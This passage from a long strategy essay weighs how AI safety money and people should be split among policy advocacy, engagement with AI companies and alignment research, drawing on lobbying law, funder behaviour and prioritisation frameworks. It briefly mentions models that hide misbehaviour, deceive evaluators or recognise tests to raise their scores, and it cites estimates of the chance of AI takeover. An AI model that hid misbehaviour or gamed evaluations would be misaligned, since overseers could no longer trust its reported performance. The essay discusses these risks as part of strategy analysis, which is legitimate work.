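He argues that one researcher can work out a proposal for dozens of advocates to take to legislators, but a handful of advocates can't get a proposal through Congress by themselves, however good it is. He also thought the field already had plenty of decent proposals that nobody had turned into bill text or found a sponsor for. If dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, research that might influence a law in ten years is a poor use of scarce people.

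Suppose there were 150 researchers and 50 advocates. Moving 50 researchers into advocacy would double the number of advocates and cut research by a third. That would be worthwhile if the least useful third of the research was achieving very little, as Green-Lowe in effect claimed. He was also trying to raise money for an advocacy group that badly needed it, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

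There are a few good replies to this argument. The ratio depends on how one classifies think-tank analysts who both write reports and brief Senate staff on them. Many researchers would also make bad lobbyists, so the 50 who moved might not double what advocates get done. Some of the important proposals may need more research first, which MIRI's Lisa Thiergart thought was true of regulation in general. Leicht finds that the safety movement still has no stable demand and no proven way of explaining it to politicians, and adding advocates wouldn't by itself fix either problem.

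The ratio Green-Lowe gave in 2025 is also out of date as of December 2026. Advocates have had far more money since Public First began spending, and Congress now has several bills for them to work on. His broader view that advocacy is neglected does have other support, since Rethink Priorities, a research group, has said the same.

### Who can change jobs

Alignment researchers can move fairly easily between universities, nonprofits and companies. Many can also become evaluators, as Joe Benton did. Moving into politics is harder. Leicht calls political talent a serious bottleneck, because people in Washington distrust newcomers who arrive with money and no track record. A new group needs senior people with long-standing reputations there, and he warns that such people won't take orders from funders about tactics.

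The strategies therefore don't compete much for specialists. When a lobbying group hires a former chief of staff, alignment research doesn't lose a researcher. But the strategies do compete for founders, managers, writers and grantmakers, who are scarce. Michael Belinsky ran the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences until the OpenAI Foundation hired him in July. By November, Schmidt's website listed no successor, and the programme had announced no winners from the three funding calls it closed this year.

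Pay draws people to the companies. The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds advertises engineering jobs at $250,000–350,000, which is generous for a nonprofit, and Schmidt offers visiting fellows $160,000, but neither can offer shares in a company whose value may double. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that as companies hire professors and students away from universities, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. A student who becomes an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind still works on safety but can no longer advise a regulator as an independent expert.

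Funders are trying to make such moves cheaper. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, offers up to $200,000 to those who want to switch to AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and takes 12 days on average to decide. Excluding a newer programme that helps people start projects and organisations, it had made 1,276 grants by November, nearly all this year. But these averaged only about $7,000, so most paid for a project or a trip rather than a career change.

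### Attention

A foundation can move money from one strategy to another, but nobody can move attention that way. The time a senator spends thinking about AI would not otherwise go to alignment research. Advocates compete for her attention mainly with one another and with people who want to talk about electricity bills, jobs or children's safety.

Leicht observes that when AI money enters a race, the race tends to become about AI. He says this has led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no position on AI. A group that spends heavily to elect one candidate may therefore make many others harder to talk to about it.

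Executives' attention is more of a shared resource, since the same few people decide whether to oppose a bill and whether to delay a model. Anthropic's leaders spent part of the autumn defending their draft federal bill to many of the same people who were asking them to give evaluators better access. Technical researchers rarely need an executive's time, except when they want a company to adopt an expensive method.

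### What US law allows charities to do

Most AI safety nonprofits in the United States are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct what they give, but the law bans the charities from taking part in election campaigns and limits their lobbying. A charity can choose a fixed lobbying limit based on its spending: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year.

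| Charity's annual spending | Lobbying allowed | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

A charity can spend at most a quarter of its lobbying allowance on urging the public to contact legislators. The limits most restrict the largest charities, which could best afford a lobbying team.

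But the legal definition of lobbying covers only attempts to influence specific legislation. A charity can publish a balanced analysis of a bill, answer a committee's written request for advice, or talk to an agency about how to apply an existing law without any of it counting as lobbying. Green-Lowe's ratio may partly reflect this. A charity has good reason to hire someone who studies liability law and call her a researcher, even if it hires her to get the law changed.

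Private foundations face a stricter rule and pay a penalty tax on grants earmarked for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. Groups that want to lobby without limit usually organise under section 501(c)(4), and their donors get no deduction. If a donor would save 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to a charity, a $100,000 gift to one costs the donor $65,000. The same gift to a lobbying group costs the full $100,000, so the group would have to do over 50% more good per dollar received to be the better use of the donor's money.

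### Funders' own caution

Funders often stay further from politics than the law requires. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers said one reason was institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Several of them plan to keep making grants through newer funds.

SFF has supported political work more openly. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. But SFF struggled in its 2026 round with how to handle controversial applicants, and some projects its evaluators had recommended got no money through that round. SFF then asked a panel of nine outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants, but gave them no veto. It doesn't want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to fund work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

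The rule about violence is easy to defend after the attack on Sam Altman's house. The second rule is harder to apply, because a hunger strike outside a company's office might inflame some people and persuade others. A cautious panel will tend to reject grants its members can't agree on, and they will agree far more easily on interpretability research than on a protest.

### Do incentives favour the inside game?

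In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (2026), Raymond Douglas thinks people working on AI safety put too much effort into getting close to the leading companies and too little into holding them publicly to account. He wants a mixture of both. But nobody assigns people to roles, so they choose roles based on what their careers and social circles reward, and he thinks those rewards mostly favour getting close to the companies.

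Douglas's evidence begins with Coefficient, whose grant to OpenAI came with a board seat and may have been larger than everything then being spent on technical AI safety. He writes that Coefficient's governance grants are "basically all inside game" and that it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Its former chief executive and its head of worldview investigations both left to join Anthropic. Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety groups, has many desks for company staff and, as Douglas understands it, withdrew MIRI's access because MIRI played the outside game. Junior researchers value mentors at frontier companies, and he has heard that some people apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at one.

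The grant figures support part of this. Coefficient provided about 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's table, so if Douglas is right about its tastes, they shape most of the field. His claim about pause campaigns is harder to check because Coefficient's database is incomplete. It omits a $160 million grant announced in July, so Coefficient may have made other grants that aren't listed there.

The funding is more varied than he suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's work, also gave $29 million through SFF's 2026 round and helps fund Lightcone Commons, whose application evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The German investor Jan Beckers has funded an initiative for AI whistleblowers through his foundation, and Astralis is looking into work on company oversight.

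The division also depends heavily on what counts as the inside game. Douglas puts Redwood Research on the inside because of the people it associates with, but Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the July break-in and published what it found. Most technical research belongs to neither the inside nor the outside game, so a large technical budget doesn't by itself show that funders are trying to win anyone's favor.

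Even a perfect breakdown of the grants wouldn't show that the inside game gets too much money, because it might deserve 90% if it achieved more with each dollar. The best support for the claim that it gets too much is probably Wiblin's view that public scrutiny of the companies has achieved a lot with modest effort, though there are few examples of lasting change.

Douglas has a stronger argument about incentives for individuals. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that nearly everyone in an AI company whose job is to raise the alarm could lose a fortune by doing so. If a risk evaluator holds $5 million in shares and her warning would lower the share price by 10%, giving it would cost her $500,000. Paying her in cash would remove that problem at little cost, without requiring anyone to leave the company.

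### When AI company staff become donors

Douglas expects the tilt to grow as Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation start giving on a large scale. The Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a grant that led to tough restrictions on the company could shrink the Foundation's endowment. AI safety groups have no way to apply to the Foundation for money, and three people are publicly named on the team that handles such grants.

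Some Anthropic employees were already giving to politicians before the company's shares began trading. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 donations from Anthropic staff, worth more than $880,000, in federal records up to the end of March 2026. The donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, so there were only about 70 of them. These donations are "hard money", which goes straight to a campaign, unlike super PAC spending. Federal law caps them at $3,500 per candidate per election, so large donors have to divide their money among several candidates.

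Gifts to political committees can be much more concentrated. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races over two years, including $250,000 that one engineer gave to Public First. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported that a single Anthropic employee had given all the money a new committee supporting Bores had received by the end of 2025.

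Leicht objects to this pattern partly because of what the money achieves. He thinks political spending has two thresholds. The first is getting a politician to care, which is fairly cheap. It takes a message that suits her voters and enough support for her to stick to it. The second is getting her elected, which is expensive, and opponents can cancel out a big campaign with a fraction of the money. Once a group has crossed the first threshold with its natural allies, most of its next million goes into fights over the second. He would rather donors crossed the first threshold in every political camp.

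That takes more organisations than exist. A candidate on the populist left won't want help from a group with ties to the companies, and a pro-business moderate won't want to be seen with the usual supporters of regulation. Leicht also expects less of a backlash if the money is spread across more groups. So he tells future donors to write down what they want from policy and commit money before their windfall arrives, so that someone has time to build a group around those goals.

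Leicht considers the case for concentrating instead. If Democrats are going to write the law, and no Democrat can win without unions and child safety groups, one well-funded coalition may achieve more than ten small ones. November's election strengthens that case a bit, but Democrats still can't pass a law without Republican help, which a coalition built to please Democrats will struggle to get. Leicht's own plan would also be hard to staff, because ten new organisations would each need experienced operatives, who he says are scarce.

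Donations from AI company employees create a conflict of interest wherever they go. An Anthropic employee may sincerely want strict rules and still prefer the ones that Anthropic already follows. If she holds $20 million in shares, a treaty that halved their value would cost her $10 million, so she has a reason to find transparency laws more sensible than a halt. An advocacy group that depends on fifty donors like her knows without being told which proposals would upset them.

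On the other hand, these donors know the technology better than almost anyone else, and some of them are paying for laws that their employer's competitors spend millions to defeat. Refusing their money would leave political funding to people who worry less about the risks. It would help if outsiders could at least see who was paying. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues this about Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, which doesn't have to name its donors when it finances a super PAC. Leading the Future isn't fully transparent either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives to it "in a personal capacity", which lets the company say it is staying out of the elections.

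Two funders have gone further than disclosure. Coefficient now invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it won't profit from the policies it supports. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and still planned to raise about $100 million this year. A group that lobbies for a halt could adopt Astralis's rule, but it would turn away some of the richest people who agree that AI is dangerous.

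## Attempts to rank the three strategies

Funders rank the strategies every time they divide a budget, but very few people have compared them in writing and explained their method. The philosopher Leonard Dung did so in *Evaluating approaches for reducing catastrophic risks from AI* (2024). He assesses alignment research, research on when advanced AI will arrive, policy research, slowing or halting AI research, and controls on computing power. He judges each approach by its chance of success, how much good it would do if it succeeded, how well it avoids doing harm, and whether it has useful side effects. He finds strengths and weaknesses in all five, thinks many of them complement one another, and doesn't say which is best.

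Dung's criteria help most when two approaches have the same expected benefit. A treaty campaign with a 5% chance of removing 20 percentage points of risk and a security project with a 50% chance of removing two points each remove one point on average. The third criterion could decide between them, because a treaty that collapsed might restart the race with a larger stock of chips, while a failed security project would probably do little damage. But the criteria have no fixed weights, so two people could agree with all his assessments and still fund different approaches. His list also doesn't fit the three strategies exactly. Working out what a rule should say is different from getting a legislature to pass it, and none of his five approaches is mainly about changing a company's decisions.

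Holden Karnofsky avoided choosing a single plan in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (June 2023). He thinks people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail unless several particular things go right, and he doesn't think AI risk is like that. He believes humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and discovers nothing surprising. He would therefore try several kinds of work and do more of whatever succeeds.

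For each kind of work, Karnofsky asks what a small success would do, and whether a huge one could put the world in a very good position even if the others were going badly. In alignment, a small success might be one convincing demonstration that a model had learned to hide its misbehaviour, and a huge one would be a cheap method that works on systems far beyond human ability. For safety standards, a small success is a voluntary rule that makes companies more careful even though they can partly evade it. A huge one is the US government adopting the rule and imposing it on other countries, through sanctions or cyberwarfare if necessary. He admits that information security has no comparable huge success, apart from one rather far-fetched case.

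Karnofsky has views on which work needs more people, but thinks most readers can reasonably choose by personal fit. That is good advice for someone choosing a career, but much less useful to a foundation, which can hire people with any skills. His approach also depends on his fairly hopeful view of the baseline odds. He accepts that people who think those odds are terrible, as MIRI does, need something more like a plan. He has since joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife, so readers may want to discount his support for careful AI companies, though he calls helping them the riskiest item on his list.

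### What expert panels can settle

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates by 272 experts of the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. The experts gave one estimate assuming the world carries on as now and another assuming organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

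They expected those efforts to help a lot. The average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from about 17% to 9% for misalignment, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. No risk fell below 5%.

A funder can't tell from these figures which strategy would produce the reduction. The researchers deliberately kept their description of the efforts short, so one expert may have imagined a strict law and another a cheap technical fix. They also didn't ask which measures would work or how easy each risk would be to reduce. The estimate for competition fell by the largest proportion of the three, which might mean the panel thinks governments can restrain the race. But different experts rated different risks, and the first estimate for competition has a confidence interval of 12% to 22%, so the larger drop is weak evidence for that view.

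The panel held governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, scoring them 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk, while the public and other affected people mostly got 2 or 3. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. A company can score highly on all three and still ignore everyone who tries to influence it, so the scores are weak support for choosing engagement and policy over research.

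Another panel ranked projects within technical research. For *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated 105 research areas on importance and tractability. They favoured early warning and monitoring, such as testing whether a model deceives people or would help them make weapons. All but one specialist rated at least one area as both important and tractable, but with so many areas this would be likely even if they thought few were promising. Someone who rated all 105 and had a 5% chance of liking each would have a 99.5% chance of liking at least one. The results could help a funder who has already chosen technical research, but the specialists didn't compare it with lobbying.

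### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who try to give money where it does the most good often use a three-part test. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. Multiplied together, they give the good done by an extra dollar:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

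Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million increases a $10 million field's funding by 10% but a $100 million field's by only 1%. If research has ten times as much money as advocacy, the next dollar would do more good in research only if the same percentage increase in funding would do more than ten times as much good there as in advocacy.

A rough application to the three strategies looks like this:

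| | Scale | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy advocacy | Very large if rules bind every developer | Low for a treaty, better for disclosure laws | High, though less so since the 2026 election spending |
| Engagement | Large at companies that listen, small elsewhere | Good for cheap repairs, poor for costly changes that last | High for public scrutiny, lower for safety work inside companies |
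| Technical alignment research | Very large if a method works on far stronger systems and companies use it | Good for known faults, unknown for superintelligence | Lowest, at least in philanthropic money |

In a review for Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens recommended advocacy over research, mainly because he judged it more neglected and more tractable. He thinks researchers know enough about alignment to be confident that they are nowhere near solving it, while it is less clear what it would take to get good regulation. He also sees the near-success of California's SB 1047 as evidence that advocates weren't far from a win. The two misalignment projects he ranks highest are talking to policymakers about extinction risk and writing bills that they can sponsor.

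He answers the usual objections fairly briefly. Delaying AI would delay its benefits, but he thinks the risk of extinction easily outweighs a few decades of delay. AI might also protect people from other extinction risks, but he estimates those at a tenth or a hundredth of the risk from AI. He is more concerned that advocacy can backfire. He thinks it already has, because people who heard that AI would be enormously important decided to build it first. He therefore wants advocates to stress that AI is dangerous no matter who builds it.

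The review has some large gaps, most of which Dickens points out himself. Rethink Priorities' summary describes it as covering 34 areas and 77 organisations, but Dickens says he reviewed only two areas, advocacy on AI risk and AI's effects on animals. He excluded alignment research before listing any projects, partly because he lacked the expertise to find neglected ones. He had three months and no background in policy, and he sometimes had only an hour for a topic that could have filled a dissertation. The summary estimates that putting safety proposals into practice gets less than 10% as much money as research, but Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to measure how the money is divided.

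His argument about tractability also has a problem. Not knowing what good regulation would take leaves room for hope, but regulation may equally turn out to be harder than alignment. Later events partly support him, since California passed a law on the next attempt, though without the provisions the companies had fought hardest.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, makes a similar case by pointing to good practices that companies have yet to adopt. In SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, which the essay cites, the best company scored 35%, while an imaginary company that adopted every good practice found at any of them would score 59%. Even the best company could therefore gain 24 points by copying the others. The remaining 41 points would take practices that no rated company follows, and some of those may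 still need research. The essay concedes that nobody knows how to reliably align a superintelligence, but treats this as a reason to win more time through politics.

The essay also uses Greenblatt's estimates, which put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if a small team inside each company is trying to prevent it and 7% under a strong international agreement. These estimates indicate how much an agreement might reduce the risk, but not how likely another advocate is to bring one about. According to the essay, Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of the reduction. The essay's author says he has an interest in the conclusion because his think tank does advocacy.

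### When the test gives the wrong answer

Scale is hard to define when strategies depend on one another. Suppose safety requires both a working method, which has a 40% chance of existing in time, and its adoption by companies, which has a 50% chance. The chance of safety is then 20%. Guaranteeing the method would raise it by 30 points, to 50%, and guaranteeing adoption would raise it by 20 points, to 40%. Guaranteeing both would raise it by 80 points, which is 30 more than the two separate gains combined. If adoption were already certain, guaranteeing the method would add 60 points instead of 30. Two analysts who agree on all the facts could therefore give alignment research very different scores. As the earlier worked model also showed, a funder can't score each strategy separately and pick the highest.

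Strategies can also replace one another. In the 2023 talk *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel divided the possible responses into safety knowledge, defences and constraints. If knowledge and defences are well advanced, the world may need less stringent constraints, and slow progress on one approach may increase the need for the others. An approach might therefore be neglected because the others have made it less necessary. A successful policy campaign for a pause could also make alignment research less tractable, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, researchers may need more capable systems both to study and to use in their work.

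The test is also weak when success is all or nothing. A bill with 59 votes in a Senate that requires 60 fails, just as one with 40 does. Suppose a treaty campaign needs $100 million to succeed and has $10 million. It looks extremely neglected, but another $10 million would achieve nothing, whereas the same amount would make the campaign succeed if it already had $90 million.

The test is still partly useful because nobody knows where the threshold is. If the necessary amount were equally likely to be anything from $10 million to $110 million, each extra $10 million within that range would add ten percentage points to the chance of success. But if it were probably close to $110 million, early donors would achieve little unless others followed. They should then find out what other donors plan to do before considering which cause is most neglected. Failed attempts can also have some value, as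 SB 1047 did for the law that came after it.

Karnofsky and Dickens respond to thresholds in nearly opposite ways. Karnofsky prefers work where some success helps a little and a lot of success helps a lot. Dickens wants advocates to try drafting bills that would be enough to prevent extinction by themselves, since there may be only a few years left. Karnofsky's preference makes sense if the world already has decent odds of avoiding disaster, because small gains add up. If disaster is nearly certain without a halt to AI development, small gains may not prevent it, and Dickens's long-shot bills look better.

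### Telling progress from activity

Alignment researchers usually learn whether something they tried worked sooner than people who pursue the other two strategies. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested could train a small model in about half an hour and then get a score. But no experiment directly shows how a method tested on a small model would perform on a system that could take over.

People who try to influence companies often learn within weeks or months whether a company made the decision they wanted. Evaluators can report a gap in monitoring and see whether the company closes it. It takes longer to learn whether a promise will last, because the company first has to face a good reason to break it. For example, OpenAI's promise of computing power looked like a major success for less than a year.

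Legislative campaigns are slower still. Well over a year passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, and almost a year after the new law took effect there is little evidence that it has reduced any risk. 80,000 Hours warns that advocates may find it hard to know whether they are influencing the right people. A slow campaign can still be the best choice, but its supporters have fewer chances to correct a mistake, especially if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

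Supporters of all three strategies can mistake being busy for being effective. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." This is probably sound advice about how Washington works, but the meetings can be useless too.

The head of CeSIA proposes instead counting the policymakers whose views have shifted. A policymaker first knows that serious people are worried, then becomes convinced, then pushes for safety, and finally does so even when it harms their own interests. By this count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. Only about three had reached the last stage.

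This is a better measure than meetings because it concerns the effect on the person the advocate met, but it is hard to get right. The essay reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", and takes this as a sign that hardly anyone is thinking about the worst risks. Yet it also describes a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, although the around ten groups behind it privately take catastrophic risk seriously. Counting words would miss all of those groups. Even a policymaker who is convinced has reached only the stage of attention, and may never pass a law.

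Paper counts and higher test scores are also unreliable measures of progress in alignment research. Scores may rise because a model has become better at recognising tests. For engagement, the easiest mistake is to confuse access with influence. An adviser may meet the chief executive every month without changing what the company does.

Each strategy would be easier to judge if the people pursuing it wrote down in advance what failure would look like. Advocates could name the office they expect to sponsor a bill and the date by which they would change tactics. An adviser to an AI company could name a costly decision she expects to change within a year, and researchers could predict how well a method will work on the next generation of models. These predictions wouldn't make the strategies directly comparable, but they would make it harder to justify continuing any of them just because people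 are busy working on it.

### The beliefs that decide the ranking

Garfinkel argued in the same talk that people should mostly act as if the world is on a "tightrope", meaning that catastrophe is a real possibility but careful action can prevent it. *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* explains that this is the only scenario in which anyone's actions matter, whatever its probability. That is a good reason not to plan for a world that is certainly safe or certainly doomed, but it doesn't settle the ranking, because tightrope scenarios differ in which strategy would work. For example, governments might be ready to act while alignment is hopeless for now, or they might do nothing while a cheap alignment method would save everyone. Someone choosing between advocacy and research has to judge which of these is more likely.

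How soon someone expects transformative AI only partly determines how they rank the strategies. Dickens gives a 25–75% chance that it arrives within five years and concludes that advocates need more support, because most current safety work would take decades to produce results. Greenblatt also plans for situations with little time but would focus most effort on AI companies. They disagree largely because Dickens expects more from governments.

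Competition also complicates the question of companies' good faith. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky said that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting people who want to be at the frontier. The rival executives' endorsement of a slowdown in September 2026 is weak evidence against this, though endorsing a slowdown is easy. If he is right, even sincere leaders can achieve only a limited amount alone. That could be a reason to seek binding rules, or to keep careful people at the frontier until such rules exist.

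The table shows which strategy each answer favors if a person's other beliefs stay the same. The last belief matters more for choosing a job than for dividing a budget.

| Belief | Answer | Priority it favours | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | Mostly solved | Policy and engagement against misuse and reckless developers | Adrià Garriga-Alonso, roughly |
| | Hard, but solvable in time | Alignment research | Jan Leike |
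| | Too hard to solve in time | Policy, especially a halt | MIRI |
| Time left | A few years | Advocacy that pays off quickly, and methods companies can use now | Dickens, who stresses the advocacy |
| | Long enough for slow work | Fundamental alignment research | Lisa Thiergart, who saw MIRI's longer-term advantage in research |
| Readiness of governments | Advocates can get them to act | Policy | Dickens; the head of CeSIA |
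| | They probably won't act in time | Engagement and ready-to-use research | Greenblatt in 2025; Scott Alexander |
| Good faith of companies | Some leaders will make real sacrifices | Engagement, including work at a careful company | Dario Amodei; Karnofsky, for leaders who have earned trust |
| | Competition will defeat good intentions | Policy, and research outside the companies | Joe Benton; Yoshua Bengio |
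| Replaceability of staff | Less careful people would take their jobs | Engagement, with safety staff staying in their posts | Many of Benton's former colleagues |
| | The best people are very hard to replace | Engagement through collective bargaining or threats to leave | Alexander; 80,000 Hours, on how much leverage staff have |
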